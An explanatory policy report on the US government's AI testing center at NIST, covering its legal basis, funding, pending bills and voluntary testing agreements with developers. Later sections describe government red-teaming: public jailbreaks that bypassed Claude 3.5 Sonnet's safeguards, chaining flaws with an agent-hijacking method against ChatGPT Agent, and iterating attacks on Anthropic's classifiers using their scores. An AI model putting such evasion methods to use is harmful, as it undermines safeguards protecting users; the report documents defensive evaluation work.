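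The Department of Homeland Security knew more about the dangers than NIST did. Its cybersecurity agency works with the companies that run power grids and water systems, and another office deals with weapons of mass destruction. Biden's order required the department to study how AI might help someone make such weapons. But unlike NIST, it had no tradition of testing commercial software and publishing comparable results. It also runs border and immigration enforcement and buys AI for those purposes, so some developers and foreign partners might have hesitated to treat it as a neutral tester.

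The NSA had the hacking expertise, and in September 2023 it announced a center for AI security. But it had limited knowledge of biology, and its secrecy was a drawback, especially since the Dual_EC_DRBG affair had made many cryptographers reluctant to trust its technical advice. The Energy Department's laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, were another option.

NIST did not have to match other agencies' expertise, because it could ask them for help. Kelly described using specialists from defense and intelligence for cyber risks, and from Homeland Security, the health department and the Energy Department for biological ones. The choice in 2023 was therefore mostly about who would lead the work and deal with the companies.

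The question of where to put AI oversight remained open in Congress after the administration chose NIST. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most extreme AI risks and listed several options for who would run it, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

### The trust argument

The main argument for a tester without regulatory power is that companies will tell it more. A company knows things about its model that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as which safeguards failed in its own tests. If the tester can fine the company or block a release, anything the company volunteers may be used against it, so its lawyers will advise sharing only what the law requires. A tester without those powers removes much of that risk and can offer useful help in return.

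In the 1970s, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 the reports have gone instead to NASA, which does not regulate pilots and removes their names before sharing what it learns.

NIST's leaders made a similar argument. Tabassi told the House that "as a non-regulatory agency" NIST prided itself on its strong partnerships, and that its open procedures led people to trust and use its work. Laurie Locascio, who was NIST's director when the institute began, told Bloomberg Government that the agency had worked with companies for decades and had "a pretty seamless relationship" with them. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) also mentioned NIST's lack of regulatory authority and its long record of working with the private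 sector when it joined 49 other groups in asking the Senate to establish the institute by law.

Reich thought cooperating with the voluntary system was in companies' own interest because they could say they were "not grading our own homework", and because an outside test might help protect them from liability if something later went wrong. He said that, as far as he knew, no company had abandoned its commitments by the time he left.

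The other half of the argument for NIST is that people will believe its results. A regulator that has approved a product may not want to admit later that it is dangerous, and a military agency may want to buy it. NIST has less at stake. Chowdhury called its staff "the adults in the room" and saw the choice of NIST as a sign that the administration wanted to put science before politics. More than 90 groups, including OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, backed the agency's budget request for 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). Some of them may have liked NIST because it couldn't regulate them.

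The claim that companies disclose more to an agency that cannot punish them is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what the same companies would have told a regulator in 2023. There is some evidence against it. Britain's institute could not punish developers either, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading ones had not yet given it pre-release access to their models. The FDA gets enormous amounts of data from drug companies because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval.

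However, a regulator can only demand what it knows to ask for. The FDA has had decades to work out what a good drug trial looks like, while AI evaluators were still inventing their tests and needed developers to explain how the models behaved. The trust argument was therefore stronger in 2023 than it will be once there are reliable tests that a law could require.

### The replies

One objection is that a tester who depends on a company's goodwill may become too lenient. If the institute publishes the details of an embarrassing flaw, the developer might give it three days with the next model instead of three weeks. The testers know this, so they may soften the report or avoid the tests most likely to cause trouble, even if nobody asks them to. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued in 2024 that voluntary arrangements affect the design of evaluations as well as access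 to models.

The American institute's early record does not suggest extreme deference. According to Brookings, it published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and reported that its staff had bypassed the model's safeguards with publicly available methods. But Anthropic had already released the model, and one such report cannot show what the institute would have done with a more damaging result.

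Reich also worried that, because the tests were so useful to companies, the public might come to see the institute as a certifier that had declared the models safe. The staff had tested for only a few specific dangers, and he said they always took care to explain that they were not a certification agency.

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, had the opposite concern, that the work would damage NIST. McBride (2024) argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* that companies and political groups would have a strong reason to influence the results if NIST staff judged particular AI systems. He pointed to reports that NIST employees had threatened in March 2024 to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, because they feared his links to the effective altruism movement would compromise the institute's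 objectivity. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already criticized NIST's plans for AI safety research grants and described the field's findings as "often self-referential".

McBride still thought NIST was probably a good home for the institute. Judging products was also less new to NIST than he implied, since it had ranked face recognition software by developer for years and had survived the fight over battery additives. But frontier AI companies are far richer than the Oakland seller of the battery additive was, and people disagree much more about which of AI's dangers are real.

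The most serious objection is that the institute could not require companies to act on its test results. It could not require them to share information either. Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) noted that Kelly's institute could only encourage them to do so. In the summer of 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to it.

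Allen suggested in his interview with Kelly that a bank's technology chief could read the institute's guidance and ask Google or Microsoft to show that they followed it. This could work well for faults that hurt the bank, such as leaked customer data. It is less likely to work for biological weapons, because most victims of an attack would never have bought the model, and the bank has little reason to pay more to protect them. Customers therefore put the least pressure on developers over some of the dangers the center was set up to examine.

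Reich answered that the institute was meant to inform the policymakers who might write laws. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which NASA collects the reports and a separate regulator can ground an airplane. The trust argument is a good reason to separate the tester from the regulator, but it doesn't justify having no regulator. In 2023 it was still reasonable to expect Congress to create one. The Federation of American Scientists praised NIST's voluntary approach in 2024, but by September 2026 it had published a warning that such "soft law was never meant to be a permanent solution".

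## What legal basis and money does the center have?

No act of Congress establishes the center. Its staff use powers Congress gave to NIST, and most of its money comes from annual spending laws. In June 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that the center "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", and Congress had still not passed one by early December.

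### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally funds a program in two steps. An authorization establishes the program, states its duties and often names a sum. An appropriation then lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. The authorized sum is only a guide, and appropriations often fall well short of it. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, Congress authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but appropriated only about $9 billion. A bill that authorizes $100 million a year for the center would not provide any of that money without an appropriation.

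An agency can also get money without an authorization. House rules bar spending bills from funding programs that no law authorizes, but the House usually waives the rule, and every year Congress gives hundreds of billions of dollars to programs whose authorizations have expired. The center never had its own authorization, but NIST has one, and the center's work fits within NIST's duties.

### What the center rests on

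NIST's basic law formally assigns the agency's functions, including developing test methods and advising industry, to the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the NIST director. Section 278h-1 of Title 15, which Congress added with its 2020 AI law, also directs NIST to support research and standards for trustworthy AI. Neither provision mentions a testing center, but they are broad enough to cover a NIST scientist who measures how well a model breaks into computers. In law, the center is a group of NIST employees who do such work full time.

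The center can hire, test and sign agreements without a statute of its own. It can sign agreements with developers under the law that lets federal laboratories do research with companies. It can recruit under NIST's hiring powers, one of which lets the agency hire a few technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules. Congress granted that power in 2022 for five years, so it will expire in 2027 unless Congress extends it.

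The Commerce Secretary decides how to organize the people who do this work. Under a 1950 reorganization plan, almost all the functions of the department's bureaus belong to the Secretary, who can assign them to any officer or office in the department. This is why Raimondo could set up the institute, and Lutnick could rename it and change its mission, without a vote in Congress. The yearly spending act for Commerce does require the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it uses the act's money to reorganize or rename an office. The committees can object, but they cannot block the change unless Congress passes a law.

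Congress has also recognized the center by funding it. It first set aside up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024. For fiscal 2026 it again provided "up to $10 million", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Courts sometimes treat such funding as a sign that Congress accepts an office, so a lawsuit claiming that the center is illegal would probably fail.

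But "up to" sets a maximum, not a minimum. NIST could spend $4 million on the center and use the rest for other research. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), after the Indian Health Service closed a program for disabled children in the Southwest. The service had paid for the program from a general appropriation and repeatedly described it to Congress. The justices unanimously held that courts could not review the decision to close it, because no law required the service to spend the money that way.

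The Commerce Secretary could probably close the center on the same reasoning. Section 278h-1 would still require NIST to support AI standards, and the Information Technology Laboratory could do that work. But no law would require anyone at NIST to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities.

### The bills of 2024

Two bills in 2024 would have changed this. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April. It would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, under that name, within NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote that summer. If the bill had become law, Lutnick could not have removed the word "safety" from the institute's legal name in 2025 without another vote in Congress.

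The House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in September 2024. The bill would also have kept the testers in NIST, as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and would have authorized $10 million for one year.

Both bills relied on voluntary cooperation and gave the testers no regulatory power. Neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and both died when that Congress ended in January 2025. When the new administration took office, the institute had no more legal protection than Biden had given it.

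### The bills of 2026

Obernolte returned to the subject at a House hearing in January 2026. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him as saying it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". He wanted a center whose evaluations existing regulators could use in their own industries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also supported establishing the center by statute, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength.

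In February the same four senators introduced a new Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, which would give the center a legal basis. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* says the bill would also require NIST to develop its own teams to attack and defend AI systems. The bill would expand federal powers to hire technical experts and bar entities controlled by foreign adversaries from using NIST's resources. Much of it concerns broader research measures, such as prize competitions and at least 20 public datasets. It does not seem to have had a committee vote.

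In April, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put a similar provision into a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). It would require the NIST director to establish the center if Congress provides money, and authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027 only. The NIST director or someone the director chooses would run the center. Lieu's bill lets the center choose among its listed activities, including benchmarking models, so a future director could still neglect pre-deployment tests without breaking the law. But it would give employees and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity. The provision would expire after six years.

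On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, ten times its appropriation. Transformer reported that the draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The draft would also have the center license and oversee independent verification organizations, private bodies that audit frontier models.

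The center would then have some regulatory power, though more over auditors than over developers. As Transformer described the draft, a company would have been legally required to hire a licensed auditor but free to ignore the auditor's recommendations, even if the auditor found its protections against model theft too weak. The center could have judged whether the auditor was competent, and might have revoked its license if it was not. Those decisions are close to regulation, which is one reason to separate the center from a measurement agency.

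The draft also had a provision that would block many state laws on how companies develop AI, and most Democrats found that provision too broad. In addition, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. For both reasons, the sponsors split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The bill on the center, the AI Security and Innovation Act, was much more modest. It would keep the center in NIST, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The mid-June text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for what the center would have to do.

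Under this text, the center's director must set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries. The director also has 180 days to publish a definition of frontier systems. This would make pre-deployment testing one of the center's legal duties, although developers could still refuse to take part.

The bill would also give the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Transformer reported that in 2026 the center had little influence on decisions to release or restrict particular models, although it had tested at least one of them. Under the bill, officials could no longer lawfully leave the director out of the policy discussions, but they would not have to follow the center's advice.

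Another provision would protect information that companies give the center. The center could not publish what a developer tells it without the developer's consent, and the material would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. For example, if a developer told the center that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, a regulator could not use that admission against the company. In 2014, Congress gave similar protection to what companies tell NIST about cyber risks to critical infrastructure.

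The ban might make developers more candid, but it could also prevent the government from using the information when it most needs it. The bill does not make clear whether the ban covers the center's own test results or only what the developer provides. If it covers both, Commerce could have trouble relying on the center's tests to restrict a model, as it restricted two of Anthropic's in 2026. Congress should settle this before passing the bill.

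The bill would leave the Commerce Secretary a good deal of control. The Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The center "may" publish its evaluations, so an administration could keep them secret. The Secretary "may" also study whether to move the center to another part of the department or make it a separate agency there. Transformer wrote that the bill calls for such a study, but the bill would not require one.

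The bill's time limits are also inconsistent. It authorizes money through fiscal 2032 but expires five years after enactment. If the president signed it in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last year of authorized funding.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers the licensing of auditors. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the cosponsors. It would require the most from the largest developers, including risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, says the government could revoke an auditor's license if its work proved unreliable. A new Under Secretary for AI Security at Commerce would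 handle the licensing, according to the newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. So if Congress passed both bills as introduced, NIST would keep the testers and another part of Commerce would oversee the auditors.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte told a broadband conference that the process was "frustratingly slow", but he hoped to combine the pieces and get a floor vote in December.

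Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. Trahan now has less reason to compromise. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues wrote that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her November 19 outline would keep state laws in place where they protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

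A faster route might be the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. NIST's 2020 AI duties became law as part of one of these bills. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over defense spending and Iran.

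Several lawmakers wanted to attach AI provisions to the defense bill, but the ones Lau and colleagues listed on December 1 dealt with exports of advanced chips to China, not with the center. A provision on the center could still appear in the final text, since negotiators often add unrelated bills late. But House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export restrictions, and there was no comparable public campaign for the center.

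### The budget

Articles give different figures for the center's budget. The Associated Press reported $10 million a year, which is the appropriation. Transformer gave about $15 million for 2026 because it added half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that the center is to receive over two years. The larger figures of $20 million and $100 million come from authorization bills, and the center has received none of that money.

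These differences also explain why the two outlets compared the center's funding with that of Britain's institute differently. The Associated Press reported that the center had about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding. Both comparisons fit a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

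The Technology Modernization Fund is an odd source of money for testing AI models. Congress created it in 2017 so that agencies could replace old computer systems without waiting for the next year's budget. A board of federal technology officials chooses the projects, and agencies usually have to repay at least part of what they receive. While the loan lasts, it adds 50 percent to the center's appropriation. When it ends, the center's budget will fall by a third unless Congress replaces the money. Any repayment would have to come from later budgets, reducing them further.

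The center's $10 million appropriation has to cover salaries, computing and specialists in several kinds of weapons, and AI companies pay far more than the government. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, a little under $300,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, more than 40% of the current appropriation. The center can save money by borrowing specialists from other agencies, but those agencies may need them back in an emergency, which is probably when the center would need them too.

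Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill insufficient, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, also wanted more. A House procedural rule had capped the bill at $20 million, according to Transformer. At the June meeting Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say "exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. By August OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, the Associated Press reported. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Kratsios thought the center would benefit from more resources.

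None of them seems to have published a budget that explains the $100 million. It would have to start with how many models the center should test and how thoroughly. Reading the records of an agent's actions, for example, takes far more staff time than scoring its answers, and an uplift trial in a laboratory could take months and require paid volunteers. Ten million dollars is probably too little to do this for every major American and Chinese model, but that doesn't show that $100 million is the right amount.

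### NIST's buildings

NIST itself has a larger money problem. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined NIST's campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, where most buildings date from the 1950s and 1960s. More than 60 percent of the research buildings failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. The committee found that leaks, power failures and poor temperature control had damaged equipment and interrupted experiments. It recommended spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year for at least 12 years on repairs and new construction.

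In December 2025, a windstorm cut the power at the Boulder campus and a backup generator failed. The campus's official time signal drifted by about five millionths of a second. Few people would notice this, but some laboratories and communications networks need more precise time.

Model testing depends less on buildings than precise physical measurement does. Testers can run most evaluations on rented computers, so a leaking roof in Gaithersburg doesn't affect the results. Classified testing, however, needs guarded rooms and approved computers, which take time and money to build. The center can use other agencies' rooms, but then its work depends on their schedules.

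NIST pays for repairs from a separate construction account, so they do not compete directly with the center's $10 million. But the same congressional subcommittees decide both amounts and have a limited total to divide among NIST, the rest of Commerce, the Justice Department and the science agencies. Members of Congress also direct much of the construction account to projects at universities. If senior NIST officials ask for ten times as much for the center, they will have to explain why it should come before their failing laboratories. This is a practical argument for giving the center its own budget outside NIST, though the center would then have to pay for the help of NIST's scientists and administrative staff or lose it.

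### Should Congress write the center into law?

Supporters of a statute mostly want continuity. Transformer argued that it would partly protect the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A more stable center might also attract better staff. Engineers who can earn several times as much at an AI company may accept lower pay for important work, but they are less likely to if the office could vanish after the next election. A law would also let developers make longer agreements and know how the government may use what they share.

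The main reason to act before January is that the AI Security and Innovation Act has already passed its committee without a dissenting vote. The next Congress will have new committee chairs and many more AI proposals to debate, and Trump will still be able to veto whatever it passes. Combining this limited bill with a dispute over state laws could delay it for years.

The case for waiting to establish the center in law is that Congress may soon want something stronger. On November 10, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require government reviews of some models. The NSA would carry them out under rules from Commerce, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Other proposals would put testing in the Energy Department. If Congress adopts either approach soon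 after establishing a voluntary center in NIST, two offices could end up doing similar work. Establishing the center could also give members an excuse to put off the harder decision about compulsory testing. But in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain, so Congress could wait for a better law and pass nothing.

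The AI Security and Innovation Act would hardly prevent the center from adapting to new models. It lets the director define a frontier system, update the definition and evaluate any other relevant AI system. This weakens one argument for never passing a statute, which is that the methods of testing AI change quickly and an office without fixed duties can change with them. An administration can now move staff from chemical weapons to cyberattacks in a week if a new model makes that necessary.

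Even a statute may protect the center less than its supporters hope. Congress established the US Agency for International Development in law in 1998, but in 2025 the Trump administration ended most of its programs and moved the rest to the State Department. A legal name can also matter less than it seems, since in September 2025 Trump let the Defense Department use "Department of War" as a secondary title without waiting for Congress to change the legal name.

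Congress could protect the center's budget more directly in a spending act. It could provide "not less than" $20 million instead of "up to" that amount, and forbid Commerce to use any funds to close or move the center. An administration that ignored these conditions would break a specific spending law, and the Government Accountability Office could investigate. Congress would have to renew the conditions in each year's spending act, but it could add them without first deciding whether testing should become compulsory.

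## What do the voluntary agreements with developers provide?

The center's first two voluntary agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were memorandums of understanding, which usually record what both sides intend to do without giving either a way to enforce it in court. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the center would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The center and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The center planned to work with UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

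According to NIST, the center had already renegotiated its two older agreements to follow the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan when it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers would still give the center access to their models before and after release. NIST had written mostly about safety in 2024, but in 2026 it emphasized national security and "the state of international AI competition" and did not mention the British institute. The agreements also allow classified tests, in which evaluators can use methods that the government keeps secret.

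NIST says that developers "frequently" reduce or remove a model's safeguards for the testers. This suggests that developers don't always do so, and that the agreements may let them choose.

### The unpublished terms

Neither NIST nor the developers seem to have published the text of the agreements, so outsiders don't know how long before a release the testers get a model, whether a developer can veto a report about it, or how much notice a developer must give before withdrawing from an agreement. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements in May 2026 without explaining why.

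Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models invites developers to offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to The Next Web (2026). Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer three. The White House finished a more detailed testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

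The agreements matter less for confidentiality than for their other terms, because general laws already protect much of what a developer hands over. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from people who request government records. But these laws don't settle whether the center may publish its own test results.

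Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions from the developer. If a company sees the questions, it may train its next model on them, even by accident, and the scores will then mean less. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that in March 2026 the center teamed up with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could let evaluators test a model without showing the company the questions or taking a copy of the model.

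### Companies without an agreement

In June, Herald Business, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement and that the government was pressing it to sign. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to do so soon. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* had left Meta out when it reported, after the May announcement, that every major American frontier developer was taking part. Amazon trains its own models and was also not among the five companies NIST had named by June, but Herald Business apparently did not count it as a major developer. No Chinese developer is known to have an agreement.

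Meta broke no law when it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without an agreement, but it gave up free advice from government specialists and perhaps some goodwill in Washington.

A developer can also cooperate for years and then leave out one model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relied on Financial Times reporting. The decision reportedly worried British officials, but their government said publicly that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic was limiting the model to selected American organizations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. That limit doesn't fully explain the refusal, because Anthropic had placed a similar one on the previous version and still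 let UK AISI test it.

The center could lose access in the same way, although an American company might be more reluctant to refuse its own government, which can pressure it in other ways.

### The tests of late 2024

Two joint evaluations with UK AISI give the most detailed public view of how the center has used its access. They covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now far behind the best models.

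NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains that the two institutes had limited time with the model before its release on October 22, 2024. They ran separate tests of its abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and also tested its safeguards. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to three "reference models" already available to the public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They needed the comparison because solving a third of a set of hacking problems, for example, doesn't by itself show how dangerous a model is. If models already on the market solve just as many, releasing one more probably adds little risk.

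In the American cyber test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public challenges and the best reference model solved 14, a difference far too small to rank them. In biology, the Americans used multiple-choice questions about research tasks. Sonnet did about as well as the reference models but usually much worse than human experts. When the testers gave it software for analyzing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. Testing the model alone would therefore have underestimated what it could do for a user with the right tools. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

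To test the safeguards, US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and most of them worked. The full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes how the institute developed the language model that graded the answers and includes the instructions given to that model, so other researchers could examine the grading.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it, on November 19. NIST's summary doesn't mention any changes Anthropic made in response.

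The evaluation of o1 followed a similar plan but had no safeguard test. OpenAI released the model on December 5, and the results were published on December 18. Specialists at the NSA and three other federal bodies helped the American testers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports results on the same number of public cyber challenges as the earlier evaluation. o1 solved 18 of them, including three cryptography problems that none of the reference models had solved. The other 15 were all the challenges that the reference models had solved between them.

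The o1 test also showed a weakness of testing before release, which is that testers may get an unfinished model that is less capable than the final one. The version OpenAI provided had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

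The main scores were:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improvement of machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
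| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the American cyber test, Sonnet came out slightly behind the best reference model and o1 came out ahead of it. In the British test, Sonnet was ahead and o1 was behind. The institutes used different challenges, so both sets of results can be correct, but a newspaper that reported only one of them would have misled its readers.

Comparing the two reports is also risky. December's reference models were the same four that the institutes had tested in November, counting the upgraded Sonnet. Yet the best British apprentice-level score among those four rose from 36% to 46%, while the best American score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57% to 49%. The models are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the institutes probably changed how they ran the tests, such as the tasks, the number of attempts or the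 software through which the models acted. NIST's summaries don't explain the score changes, which are as large as many of the differences between models.

NIST called both sets of findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have broadened them.

### Flaws that developers fixed

On the same day in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the center and UK AISI. These accounts are better evidence that testing can change products.

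OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the center's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped the center's testers understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, these flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer was logged in.

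At first the testers thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it. The work required expertise in both ordinary computer security and the particular ways language models fail, and the center had put both on one team. But customers were already using the product, so early access had not been enough to find the flaws before release.

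Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for spotting and blocking attempts to misuse its models. They tested several versions, some before deployment, and found various ways around them. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually. In one case it redesigned the safeguards' structure, because the attack had exposed a general problem that a small repair would not have fixed. Anthropic doesn't say which institute found which flaw, so readers can't tell how much the center contributed.

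Anthropic gave the testers much more than an ordinary customer gets. They could use versions of a model with no protection, partial protection and full protection, and could develop an attack on a less protected version before trying it on a more protected one. They also had internal documents about the safeguards and could see the classifiers' scores during testing. From the scores, a tester can tell whether a small change in an attack has brought it closer to working, while an ordinary attacker sees only that the model has refused.

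OpenAI gave UK AISI similarly deep access for work on its protections against biological misuse, which began in May 2025. The teams met about once a week, and by the release of GPT-5 in August the British testers had sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would have had much more trouble finding some of them, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how exposed the public was. The testing still let the company fix problems before others discovered them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credited the companies' non-public tools and information. Both companies thought continuing work was more useful than single evaluations because testers could attack each new version of a safeguard.

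All of these accounts come from organizations that wanted the cooperation to look successful. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said that the center's work had led to concrete security improvements, and referred readers to the companies' own posts. Nobody has published a list of findings that the companies rejected. Still, a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, and OpenAI gave enough detail to make its account credible.

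The repairs were also in the companies' own interest. Customers would quickly lose confidence in an agent that strangers could hijack, and fixing it took a day. Neither company described delaying a release or giving up a profitable feature because of the center's findings. These cases show that developers will accept useful advice that is easy to follow, but they provide much less evidence about how a developer would respond to advice that delayed it by several months.

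### Models the center can test without permission

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta had no agreement with the center. They used three standard tests, including one in 14 languages. They knew that at least two of the tests had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from each other, but NIST said the purpose was to learn how to run tests together.

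The center has since used this freedom mainly on Chinese models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and the center evaluated it that month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier. This estimate combines results from many benchmarks and compares the two countries' best publicly released models. American companies also had unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal systems may have been different.

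Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones in several ways. The developer cannot shorten the testing period, withhold a version or object to the report. Other laboratories can download the same file and repeat the tests. Testers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, whereas they would need the developer to do this for a closed model. But the findings can do less good, because once thousands of people have copied a model, the developer cannot fix or recall the copies, and anyone can remove the refusals. The center can warn American agencies and businesses not to use the model, or help them prepare for its abilities.

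As a result, NIST has recently published more evaluations of Chinese models than of American ones, although it has tested unreleased American models that were probably more capable. The published reports contain a good deal of information about how far China was behind but very little about the dangers of the leading models.

### Why developers cooperate

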